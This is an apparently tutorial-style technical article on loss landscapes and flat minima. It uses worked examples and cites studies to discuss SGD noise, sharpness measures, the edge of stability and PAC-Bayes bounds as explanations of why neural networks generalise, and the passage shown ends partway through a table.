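# Do flat minima explain why neural networks generalise, and what can they show about what a network has learned?

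## Loss landscapes, generalisation and structured computation

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's outputs match a collection of examples, such as labelled photographs. The network is useful only if it also generalises, meaning that it does well on new data from the same source. Deep networks, which have many layers, can generalise in conditions where classical statistical theory gives no reason to expect it. The network's error on the training examples at each setting of the weights forms a surface, and training moves across it. A common explanation is that randomness in training pushes the weights towards flat parts of this surface, where networks generalise. Other researchers look for the cause elsewhere, and some hope to use the same surface to learn how a network does its job.

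### Training and its many solutions

Write $\theta$ for the full list of weights and $f_\theta(x)$ for the network's output on input $x$. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far an output is from the correct answer $y$. On training example $i$, with input $x_i$ and correct answer $y_i$, the loss is $\ell_i(\theta)=\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$. The training loss is the average of these losses over all $n$ training examples:

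$$L(\theta)=\frac{\ell_1(\theta)+\ell_2(\theta)+\dots+\ell_n(\theta)}{n}.$$

The loss landscape is this quantity plotted as a height over all possible weight settings. Researchers estimate performance on new data using examples held out of training, called the test set. Test error is the share of test examples that the network gets wrong, and the generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss.

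Gradient descent lowers the training loss by repeatedly moving the weights a short way downhill. Working out the slope from every example is expensive, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it at each step $k$ from a small random batch $B_k$:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\frac{1}{|B_k|}\sum_{i\in B_k}\nabla\ell(f_{\theta_k}(x_i),y_i),$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Batches typically hold 32 to 512 examples, according to Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. Each batch gives a slightly different slope, so the weights jitter on their way down. That jitter is SGD noise. It shrinks as the batch grows and disappears when the batch is the whole training set.

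Modern networks often have more weights than training examples, in which case fitting the data perfectly does not determine the weights. For example, suppose we train the linear model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ on a single input $(1,1)$ with target 2. Every pair of weights that sums to 2 fits exactly, but on the new input $(1,0)$ the weights $(2,0)$ give 2, $(1,1)$ give 1 and $(0,2)$ give 0.

Starting from $(0,0)$, gradient descent can only move along the diagonal, so it stops at $(1,1)$, which has the smallest weights of these solutions. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, derived the same preference for small weights in larger linear models. They also proved that a network with only two layers and $2n+d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ input numbers each. For 50,000 colour images of 28 by 28 pixels,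 this is 102,352 weights, far fewer than image networks commonly have.

### The random-label experiment

Even if a network can represent any labelling, ordinary training may not find the weights that do so. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does. They trained the same networks with the same settings on two versions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes with 50,000 for training. One version had the original labels, and the other had a random label for each training image. They switched off the usual measures against overfitting for both.

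| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true / random labels | Test accuracy, true / random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% / 100% | 85.75% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% / 99.82% | 76.07% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 100% | 52.39% / 10.48% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 scores 10%, but the networks fitted random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random noise, the networks fitted those too. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and a thousand classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels.

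The same architecture and training recipe can produce one network that generalises and another that does not, with the same training accuracy. Classical theory explains a small generalisation gap, the difference between training and test error, by the limited capacity of the model class, which is roughly how flexibly it can fit arbitrary data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why this theory cannot be defended by saying that SGD reaches only a small, simple part of what the network could express. If that part were simple, the gap would be small for random labels too. Test error on random labels has to be high, so training error would also have to be high, but in the experiment training error was close to zero.

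The result rules out explaining generalisation by the size of the network or the training recipe alone. An explanation could still depend on the data. The architecture may also matter, because with true labels the three networks in the table fit their training data equally well but differ by 33 points on the test set.

Networks can fit their training data and still generalise badly even when the labels are true, unlike random labels, which contain nothing to learn. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained a network on photographs of house numbers in the ordinary way and reached 97.1% test accuracy. They then trained it again from the same starting weights, adding a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on further images from the same source. This second network also classified every training image correctly, but its test accuracy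 was 28.2%. The experiment shows that such bad solutions exist, but not how often SGD would find one without the added term. When Huang and colleagues plotted the loss around the two solutions, the bad one sat in a much narrower valley. Observations like this make flatness an attractive explanation for generalisation.

### Minima and three measures of sharpness

A minimum is a weight setting from which no small change lowers the loss. The connected low-loss region around it is its basin. In a network with many more weights than examples, the lowest minima usually form continuous sets, as Huang and Deng (2026) explain in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. The line $w_1+w_2=2$ in the example above is one such set.

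The slope at a minimum is zero, so the local shape depends on the second derivatives. The Hessian is the matrix that collects them, with entries $H_{ij}=\partial^2L/\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j$. For a small change $\epsilon$ to the weights at a minimum $\theta^*$,

$$L(\theta^*+\epsilon)\approx L(\theta^*)+\tfrac12\,\epsilon^{\top}H\epsilon.$$

The eigenvalues of $H$ are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions in weight space. A large eigenvalue means the loss climbs steeply in that direction, and a zero eigenvalue means it does not change to second order. Trained networks have a few large eigenvalues and a great many near zero. Even at the minima that Keskar and colleagues classed as sharp, the loss rose steeply only within a subspace with around 5% of the dimensions of weight space.

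Sharpness is how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly, and flatness is its opposite. Three measures of sharpness are widely used. The last two columns apply them to a shallow and a steep one-variable loss, each with its minimum at $w=0$. The third measure uses a radius of $\rho=0.1$.

| Measure | Formula | $L(w)=\tfrac12w^2$ | $L(w)=50w^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | $\mathrm{tr}(H)=\sum_i\lambda_i$ | 1 | 100 |
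| Largest eigenvalue | $\lambda_{\max}=\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}v^{\top}Hv$ | 1 | 100 |
| Worst rise within a radius | $\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}L(\theta+\epsilon)-L(\theta)$ | 0.005 | 0.5 |

The trace adds up the curvature in all directions, so it tracks the average effect of a small random change to the weights. *Flatness After All?* (2025) describes it as the leading measure in recent work. The largest eigenvalue measures only the curvature in the steepest direction. The third measure comes from *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020), which builds a training method around it that searches for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss.

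The three measures agree about which minimum is flatter when there is only one weight, but they can disagree when there are more. Suppose one minimum has curvatures 10 and 0, and another has 6 and 6. The first is flatter by the trace (10 against 12), but the second is flatter by the largest eigenvalue (6 against 10). The difference also matters in training. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) proves that Foret's method reduces worst-direction sharpness when each step uses the full training set, and average-direction sharpness when each step uses a single example.

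The radius over which flatness is measured also matters. The loss $\tfrac12w^2+100w^4$ has the same second derivative at zero as $\tfrac12w^2$, yet within a radius of 0.1 it rises three times as far. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, compared versions of the trace and the largest eigenvalue at different scales, adjusting both for the size of the weights. They paired each with a measure of the network's complexity, and how well the pair accounted for generalisation typically depended much more on the scale than on whether they used the trace or the eigenvalue. A claim that a minimum is flat therefore needs to specify a measure and a scale. It also needs a convention for how the weights are written, which is the source of a separate objection.

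Measures of flatness cannot always distinguish one solution from another. In the two-weight example, with half the squared error as the loss, the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0 at every solution. All three measures give $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$ the same score, although the two make different predictions on new inputs. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that in any linear model, all the optimal solutions have the same curvature. Gradient descent still selects among them, so a training algorithm can favour some solutions for reasons other than flatness.

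### Weights, mechanism and function

Sharpness is a property of a network's weights, while generalisation is a property of the function they produce, the rule that takes each input to an output. The mechanism, which is how the network computes that function internally, lies between the two. The parameter-function map, which links weights to functions, sends many weight settings to the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the computation. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings.

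Two different mechanisms can also compute the same function. For example, one mechanism could add two digits from 0 to 9 by storing the sums of all 100 pairs and looking up the answer. Another could start at the first digit and count up one at a time, as many times as the second digit. Both give the same answer for every pair, so no test of their answers on those pairs can distinguish them.

If we hide 30 of the entries, a lookup table built from the other 70 has no answer for the hidden ones, while counting gets them all right. The two mechanisms now compute different functions, so we can distinguish them by their test error.

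A third way to fill the gaps is to smooth between neighbours, which generalises on the ordinary addition table. If $3+7$ is missing, averaging the entries for $3+6$ and $3+8$, which are 9 and 11, gives the correct answer, 10. Smoothing fails at the wrap if sums wrap round after 9, as hours do on a clock. The neighbours are then 9 and 1, which average to 5, but the right answer is 0. Whether good test performance requires anything like an algorithm may therefore depend on the task.

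Structured computation here means a mechanism, such as counting, built from reusable parts that each do a small step. Lookup and plain smoothing do not qualify. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* similarly defines a learned program as simple pieces composed together, each acting on only a few inputs. The limit on inputs is essential, because a piece that could take in everything at once might itself be a lookup table. The essay counts only the structure that training adds, since every network is a stack of simple operations before training starts and would otherwise meet the definition. Training adds this structure much as an engineer configures a general-purpose chip to act as one particular circuit.

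Training can move a single network from one kind of solution to another. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small datasets generated by algorithms. In some runs, test accuracy stayed at chance long after the network had fitted its training data, then rose to 100%. This sudden late jump is called grokking. The network fits the same training data before and after the jump. For modular addition, the clock-style table on a larger scale, researchers who examined the weights found a trigonometric algorithm that took shape around the time of the jump.

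### The four claims and who holds them

Arguments about flat minima run together four claims that can be true or false separately.

1. Noise favours flatness: SGD noise steers training towards flatter minima than it would reach without the noise.
2. Flatness produces generalisation: a network at a flat minimum does better on new data because the minimum is flat.
3. Generalisation requires structured computation: a network that does well on new data must be using a mechanism built from reusable parts.
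4. Landscape shape reveals structured computation: measurements of the loss around a weight setting can show whether the network uses such a mechanism.

These four claims need different kinds of evidence. The first is about the training algorithm, and someone could establish it without using a test set. The second is causal. Finding that small batches produce networks that are both flatter and better on new data would be consistent with it, but equally consistent with small-batch noise improving generalisation in some other way. The third is a claim of necessity, so one network that generalises by smoothing would refute its strict form. The fourth is about what we can infer from a measurement, and it could be false even if the other three were true, for instance if a lookup table and an algorithm could lie in equally flat basins.

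The standard account makes claims 1 and 2. Keskar and colleagues combined them in 2016, reporting that small batches led to flat minima and large batches to sharp ones that generalised worse. Huang and Deng's review shows that the account is still current, but includes two reservations: rescaling the weights can change the curvature without changing the function, and certain kinds of label noise can reverse the preference for flatness.

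A stronger form of the first reservation is a separate position that depends on none of the four claims. Its holders dispute claim 2, arguing that a quantity that changes while the function stays fixed cannot by itself explain how well the function generalises. This also weakens claim 1, which needs a settled meaning for "flat" too.

The degeneracy view comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. It keeps the general form of claim 2 but replaces curvature with degeneracy, the presence of directions in weight space along which the network's function does not change. Claim 4 also fits naturally with this view, because if degeneracy measures how complex a solution is, a change in degeneracy during training might mark a change in mechanism.

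Claim 3 belongs to the view that networks generalise by learning algorithms, which does not depend on claims 1 or 2. *Deep learning as program synthesis* sets out this view in full and suggests that singular learning theory could help make it precise. The essay hypothesises that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. Claim 3 is stronger, because "requires" rules out networks that generalise in any other way.

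## How training noise could favour flat minima

In the standard account, SGD noise keeps jolting the weights, and a jolt that would throw them out of a narrow valley in the loss may leave them inside a wide one. Over a long run, the weights should therefore end up in wide valleys. The noise also tends to be strongest in the directions where the loss curves most, as Huang and Deng note, so the largest jolts tend to be in the directions where the valley is narrowest.

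Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, model SGD as a continuous random process and derive how likely it is to be at each setting of the weights in the long run. In their model, this probability concentrates exponentially on flat minima, if flatness is defined as low curvature relative to how sensitive the network's predictions are to its weights.

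However, reaching this long-run behaviour may take far too many steps. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) argue in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* that, with a small learning rate $\eta$, jumping from one basin to another should take a number of steps that grows like $e^{1/\eta}$. The explanation also requires separate basins, whereas the minima of a large network usually form continuous sets. Ahmed and colleagues rule out such sets by assuming that barriers separate the minima and that every change to the weights near a minimum alters the predictions.

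A better argument concerns what happens within a single connected valley after the network has fitted its training data. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, showed that one kind of noise makes the weights drift slowly along the valley floor towards flatter regions.

### A network with two weights

Take a network that multiplies its input by $u$ and the result by $v$, so that $f(x)=uvx$. It has one training example, with input 1 and correct answer 1. With half the squared error as the loss,

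$$L(u,v)=\tfrac12(uv-1)^2.$$

Every point with $uv=1$ is a minimum with zero loss, including $(1,1)$, $(2,0.5)$ and $(10,0.1)$. These points form a curve, with a mirror image where both weights are negative. At any point on it, the Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}v^2&1\\1&u^2\end{pmatrix},$$

which has eigenvalues $u^2+v^2$ and 0. The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction along the curve. The trace and the largest eigenvalue are therefore the same number, $u^2+v^2$, which is 2 at $(1,1)$ and 100.01 at $(10,0.1)$. Adding 0.1 to $v$ raises the loss to 0.005 at the first point and to 0.5 at the second. Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025), in *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, use the same surface, up to a factor of 2, as an illustration. Its flattest minima are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$.

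There is no barrier between $(10,0.1)$ and $(1,1)$, so the picture of escaping from a valley does not apply. The slope of the loss is also zero everywhere on the curve, so plain gradient descent does not move along it.

### How label noise moves the weights

Now add label noise: at every step, shift the correct answer up or down by a fixed amount $\sigma$, choosing the direction at random. Write $g$ for the network's output minus this noisy label. One step of training is then

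$$u'=u-\eta g v,\qquad v'=v-\eta g u.$$

Suppose that $\eta=0.001$ and $\sigma=1$, that the weights start at $(10,0.1)$, and that the first two noisy labels are 2 and 0. The first step raises $u$ to 10.0001 and $v$ to 0.11. The second lowers $u$ to about 9.99998 and $v$ to about 0.099, both slightly below where they started. The size of each step in $u$ is proportional to $v$, which was larger at the second step than at the first, so $u$ fell overall even though the noise in the labels averaged out.

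Squaring the two updates and subtracting gives an exact rule for the imbalance between the weights:

$$u'^2-v'^2=(1-\eta^2g^2)\,(u^2-v^2).$$

As long as $\eta|g|$ is below 1, the imbalance shrinks whether $g$ is positive or negative. On the curve, the trace equals $\sqrt{(u^2-v^2)^2+4}$, so it falls as the imbalance shrinks and reaches its minimum of 2 at $u=v=1$.

For small steps $g^2$ averages close to $\sigma^2$, so the imbalance shrinks by a fraction $\eta^2\sigma^2$ per step, here about one millionth. The approximate course of training is:

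| Steps | $u$ | $v$ | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 |
| 1 million | 6.07 | 0.16 | 36.8 |
| 2 million | 3.69 | 0.27 | 13.7 |
| 4 million | 1.51 | 0.66 | 2.7 |
| 6 million | 1.06 | 0.94 | 2.02 |

The weights move across the valley much faster. At $(10,0.1)$, each step removes about a tenth of any error in the output, while new label noise keeps adding more. The output therefore fluctuates around 1, typically by about 0.23 at the start and 0.03 at the end. Without the label noise, $g$ would soon fall to zero and the weights would stay wherever they first reached the curve.

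### Noise as a penalty on the trace

The same thing happens in larger networks. Let $\theta^*$ be a minimum and $\xi$ the jitter that displaces the weights from it. The slope at the displaced point is approximately

$$\nabla L(\theta^*+\xi)\approx H\xi+\tfrac12\nabla\!\left(\xi^{\top}H\xi\right),$$

where the last gradient holds $\xi$ fixed and measures how the curvature changes from place to place. The first term averages to zero, because the jitter goes equally often in both directions. The second depends on the square of the jitter, so it does not cancel. If the valley is narrower on one side than on the other, the jittering weights meet steeper walls on the narrow side, and the average step takes them towards the wide side.

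Label noise has a property that turns this effect into a penalty on the trace. When the network fits its data, the variance of the noise in each direction is proportional to the curvature there. The pull back towards the minimum is also proportional to the curvature, so the two cancel and the jitter is equally wide in every curved direction. With batches of size $B$, its variance in each of these directions is about $\eta\sigma^2/2B$. Substituting this into the second term shows that SGD with label noise behaves, on average, as if it were minimising

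$$L(\theta)+\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4B}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(\theta).$$

In the two-weight network, this penalty gives the drift rate found above. The formula also implies that a higher learning rate, stronger label noise or a smaller batch should strengthen the bias towards flat minima.

Blanc and colleagues proved that training moves away from a perfect fit whenever a nearby perfect fit has a lower trace. Their penalty is the average squared sensitivity of the network's outputs to its weights, which is proportional to the trace at a perfect fit. Their proof covers about $\eta^{-1.6}$ steps, or about 63,000 in the example, enough to reduce the imbalance by only 6%. Li and colleagues extended the analysis to on the order of $\eta^{-2}$ steps, which is long enough for substantial movement however small the learning rate.

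Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, allowed larger learning rates. In their version, an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of the Hessian contributes

$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{2B}\,\ln\!\left(1-\tfrac12\eta\lambda_i\right)$$

to the penalty. For small steps this is close to $\eta\sigma^2\lambda_i/4B$, and adding it up over the eigenvalues gives the penalty on the trace. With larger steps it rises more than in proportion to $\lambda_i$, so it weighs most heavily on the largest eigenvalues, and it grows without limit as an eigenvalue approaches $2/\eta$.

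These theorems hold under fairly strict conditions:

- **Noise:** The labels receive fresh noise at every step, and its effect on the weights is proportional to the Hessian at a perfect fit. The basic results use squared error, though Damian and colleagues extend theirs to classification with randomly flipped labels.
- **Step size:** Li and colleagues' result is exact only in the limit of vanishing steps. Damian and colleagues need every eigenvalue to stay below $2/\eta$ by a fixed margin.
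- **Landscape:** The network varies smoothly with its weights and can fit the data perfectly. Li and colleagues also need the minima to form a smooth surface with the same number of curved directions everywhere.
- **Starting point:** Training begins at or near a perfect fit, or somewhere from which gradient descent leads to one.

The general conclusion is also weaker than in the example. Damian and colleagues prove that training passes close to a point where the slope of the penalised loss is almost zero. That point need not be the flattest minimum. In their title, "global minimizers" means weights with zero training loss.

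Their experiment suggests that the drift also occurs in practical networks. They started a ResNet18, a standard image network, from two sets of weights that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly but scored only 76% and 48% on the test set. They then continued training while flipping labels at random with probability 0.2. The trace fell in both cases. Test accuracy rose to match ordinary SGD from the first set of weights and came within 1% of it from the second. This is good evidence for the drift but weaker evidence that flatness caused the improvement, because the label noise changed the trace and the predictions together.

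### Does ordinary SGD have this noise?

Most training adds no noise to the labels, so the only noise comes from choosing batches. That noise disappears at a perfect fit because every example's gradient is then zero. The two-weight network has only one example, so it has no batch noise. Damian and colleagues point out that ordinary SGD would not have moved from either of their ResNet starting points. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) similarly reports that, in networks that multiply several weight matrices together, mini-batch SGD without label noise reached solutions with a much larger test loss than with it.

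Blanc and colleagues suggest how the argument might still apply. Training with label noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every example twice, with the label shifted up in one copy and down in the other. In the example, the two copies would have labels 2 and 0. No weights can fit both, so the batch noise persists. Real data that are hard to fit might sustain the noise in the same way, but Blanc and colleagues leave this for future investigation.

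Noise that lasts favours flat minima only if it also has the right form. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether batch noise is proportional to the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to its weights and is close to the Hessian when the network fits well. The pattern of noise across directions strongly matched the matrix in every configuration they tried, but the noise's overall strength did not follow their formula. The match in pattern supports the idea that batch noise resembles label noise while it lasts.

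Other kinds of noise produce other penalties. In Li and colleagues' analysis, noise that is equally strong in all directions penalises the sum of the logarithms of the non-zero eigenvalues and also causes random movement along the valley. Damian and colleagues constructed a case in which mini-batch SGD cycles forever, so it cannot be minimising any fixed penalty. Label noise that is uneven across directions can even favour sharper minima.

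### A stability limit without noise

Gradient descent also avoids some sharp minima without any randomness, simply because its steps have a fixed size. Suppose the weights are a distance $x$ from a minimum in a direction with curvature $\lambda$. The slope there is $\lambda x$, so after one step the distance is

$$x'=(1-\eta\lambda)\,x.$$

If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the multiplier is below $-1$, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is no more than $2/\eta$.

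With $\eta=0.1$ the limit is 20, so the minimum at $(10,0.1)$, whose eigenvalue is 100.01, is unstable. Each step there multiplies a small error in the output by about $-9$, so an error of 0.01 becomes $-0.09$, then 0.81, and the weights diverge within a few more steps. On the positive part of the curve, only the minima between about $(4.47,0.22)$ and $(0.22,4.47)$ are stable.

Gradient descent can recover from a smaller violation. Starting from $(5,0.21)$, where the largest eigenvalue is about 25, gradient descent at the same learning rate overshoots further and further, until the output is swinging between about $-2.8$ and 5.1. It then settles within about 20 steps near $(3.57,0.28)$, where the largest eigenvalue is 12.8. The rule for the imbalance explains the change, since it holds for any non-zero $g$, and here the overshooting keeps $g$ away from zero, as the label noise did before.

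In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that networks with two factors typically overshoot in this way and finish well below the limit. With four factors, gradient descent finished just under the limit. A five-layer network trained on 50 CIFAR-10 images also finished just under its limit of 200, at 199.97.

The stability limit only rules out minima that are too sharp. Once gradient descent has settled at $(3.57,0.28)$, it doesn't tend to move on to the flatter minimum at $(1,1)$. Label noise would keep moving the weights towards $(1,1)$, because its penalty on the trace favours the flatter of two minima even when both are stable.

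### The edge of stability

In the two-weight network, sharpness exceeds the limit only if training starts in a sharp place, but in larger networks training itself usually raises the sharpness. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained many networks by gradient descent on the full training set and tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. It tended to rise while it was below $2/\eta$, which they call progressive sharpening. Once it reached $2/\eta$, it hovered at or just above that value, while the training loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods. They call this regime the edge of stability.

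The learning rate sets the level at which the eigenvalue settles. In one run, Cohen and colleagues trained with $\eta=2/200$ until the eigenvalue hovered around 200, then cut the learning rate to $2/300$. The eigenvalue immediately began to rise again and levelled off near 300. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, changes the limit. For the most common form, with the usual setting of 0.9, the limit is $3.8/\eta$ instead of $2/\eta$.

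At practical learning rates, gradient descent can follow a much flatter path than it would with extremely small steps. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG image network on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, its largest eigenvalue rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Gradient descent would have needed at least 16,622 steps to stay below the limit throughout. With a learning rate of 0.16, the limit was only 12.5 and the network trained in 329 steps.

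The quadratic calculation above suggests that training should diverge at the limit. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) summarises an explanation that Damian and other researchers proposed in 2023 for why it does not. It relies on the same second-order term as the label-noise argument. If the weights oscillate with displacement $x$ along the steepest direction, the slope gains an extra part

$$\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla\lambda_{\max},$$

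and a step downhill therefore reduces the largest eigenvalue. Once the eigenvalue is below $2/\eta$, the oscillation dies away, progressive sharpening resumes and the cycle repeats. This explains how training stays at the edge, but not why the sharpness rises in the first place, which Cohen and colleagues left open. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), it rises only when the network starts out flatter than the level at which training would stabilise.

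Under SGD, sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian) does not settle at a predictable value. Cohen and colleagues found lower sharpness with larger steps and with smaller batches, consistent with the standard account. Huang and Deng argue that the edge of stability further supports this account, since batch noise usually keeps sharpness below the level that full-batch gradient descent reaches at the same learning rate. But progressive sharpening complicates the claim that training favours flat regions, because the weights move towards sharper regions for much of training, and the step size and noise limit how far they go. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that this measure of sharpness is connected to generalisation.

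### Flatter weights, same function

The two-weight network computes $f(x)=x$ everywhere on the curve $uv=1$. When label noise moves the weights from $(10,0.1)$ to $(1,1)$, the trace falls from 100.01 to 2. Apart from the jitter, the network's predictions stay the same on every input, so its test error is the same at both ends. The example supports the claim that noise favours flatness, but not that flatness produces generalisation.

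In larger networks the drift can also change the function, because weights that give the same outputs on every training example may give different outputs between those examples. Blanc and colleagues trained two-layer networks to draw a curve through points on a plane. Ordinary SGD produced curves that varied widely with the starting weights. With label noise, the network first fitted the points and then, over a much longer period, straightened the curve between them. In one comparison, the final curve had a length of about 4.3 with the noise and 5.2 without it. Blanc and colleagues also proved that, for these networks, if a curve switches between bending upwards and downwards more often than the points require, some small change to the weights lowers the penalty while still fitting every point.

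## Why flat minima might generalise better

The main argument that flat minima generalise better is that weights at a flat minimum need little precision, so they can hold little information about the training set, and the network cannot have memorised much of it. Without such an argument, it isn't obvious why flatness should help with new examples, since the weights stay fixed after training and only the inputs change.

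### Flat minima and short descriptions

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, made this argument by counting bits. Suppose that every weight lies between −8 and 8. To describe one weight, cut the range in half, write down one bit for the half that contains it, and repeat until any value in the remaining interval would do. If the network tolerates a change of 1 in either direction, four bits are always enough. If it tolerates a change of only 1/64, the description can take ten. A weight that could take any value in the range needs no bits at all. If $\Delta_i$ is the tolerance of weight $i$, the total number of bits is, up to a constant,

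$$-\sum_i\log_2\Delta_i.$$

Short descriptions help because there are few of them. Suppose we choose a code for describing networks before seeing any data. Fewer than $2^{1001}$ networks have descriptions of 1,000 bits or less. A network that gets at least 1.4% of new examples wrong has a chance of at most $0.986^{50{,}000}$ of getting 50,000 independent training examples all right. Multiplying these two numbers shows that there is less than a 1 in 60,000 chance that any network with a description this short fits the whole training set but has a true error rate of 1.4% or more.

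In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025) used a count of this kind to prove that, when a simple program generates the data and there are enough examples, the network with the shortest description among those that fit the data generalises with high probability. For example, if the program tests whether a number up to $N$ is prime and the network is trained on $n$ random cases, the network's error rate is at most of order $(\ln N)/n$. Their encoding saves bits by abbreviating repeated patterns in the weights, and does not depend on how precise the weights need to be. The theorem therefore supports the claim that networks with short descriptions generalise, but not the claim that flat minima have short descriptions.

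Flatness would have to save a great many bits. In a network with a million weights, going from ten bits per weight to four shortens the description from 10 million bits to 4 million, which still guarantees nothing with 50,000 examples. Listing the labels of 50,000 images in ten classes takes only about 166,000 bits, so the argument works only if most weights need almost no bits. This may be realistic, since *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) found that deep networks can compress their training data even when the bits for their weights are included.

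Hochreiter and Schmidhuber warned that flatness alone does not guarantee a short description. Moving any one weight to the edge of its tolerance must also change the output by the same amount. Suppose the output changes at a rate of 10 with the first of two weights and 1 with the second. Specifying the weights with tolerances of 0.1 and 1 takes as many bits as using 0.316 for both, because the products of the tolerances are equal. But if we pick values at random within these tolerances, the average squared change in the output is 0.67 for the first pair and 3.37 for the second, and correcting the larger errors takes extra bits.

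The common measures of sharpness do not always agree with the bit count either. For a fixed rise in the loss, the tolerance in each direction is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. A minimum with curvatures 5 and 5 has a slightly lower trace than one with curvatures 10 and 0.1, and its largest eigenvalue is half as large. But specifying it takes about 2.3 more bits, because the bit count depends on the product of the curvatures, which is 25 for the first and 1 for the second.

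Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also built a training method that adds an estimate of the bit count to the loss. They tried it on a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, where the lowest possible error rate was 9.27%. Ten networks trained the ordinary way ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above this rate, and ten trained with the new method ended at most 0.25 points above it. The new method also left only one of the 20 hidden units active, so the benefit of flatness is hard to separate from that of a smaller network.

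### The PAC-Bayes bound

The PAC-Bayes bound, a theorem from statistical learning theory, replaces rounding with random noise. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Take a trained network and add noise to its weights. With high probability, the noisy network's average loss on new data is at most its average loss on the training data plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the amount of information in the weights and shrinks as the number of examples grows. In the form that Foret and colleagues use,

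$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta'\sim Q}\,L_{\text{new}}(\theta')\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta'\sim Q}\,L(\theta')+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the expected loss on new data, and the loss for each example lies between 0 and 1. $Q$ is the distribution of the noisy weights, and $P$ is a distribution over weights that we choose before seeing the training data. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) explains that it is also the expected extra length when we encode the weights with a code based on $P$, which links the bound to description length.

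We must choose $P$ before training. If we could choose it afterwards, we could set it equal to $Q$, and the divergence would be zero. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the penalty would then be about 0.01 for every network, including one that had memorised random labels.

The simplest version centres $P$ on zero and $Q$ on the trained weights $\theta$. Both have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every weight. The divergence is then

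$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose that this sum is 1,000, with 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, so that $\ln(n/\delta)=\ln(1{,}000{,}000)\approx13.8$. At $\sigma=0.1$ the divergence is 50,000, and the penalty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{50{,}000+13.8}{99{,}998}}\approx0.71.$$

At $\sigma=0.5$ the divergence is 2,000 and the penalty falls to about 0.14. A network that tolerates more noise therefore gets a much better guarantee.

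These penalties limit the gap between the noisy network's loss on new data and on the training data. The noise also raises the training loss itself. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, write this rise as a separate term, which they call expected sharpness:

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,L(\theta+\epsilon)-L(\theta)\approx\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H.$$

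The approximation on the right holds for small noise at a minimum. The table applies it to two networks with the same squared weights but different traces.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Penalty | Added training loss, trace 0.4 | Added training loss, trace 4 | Total, trace 0.4 | Total, trace 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
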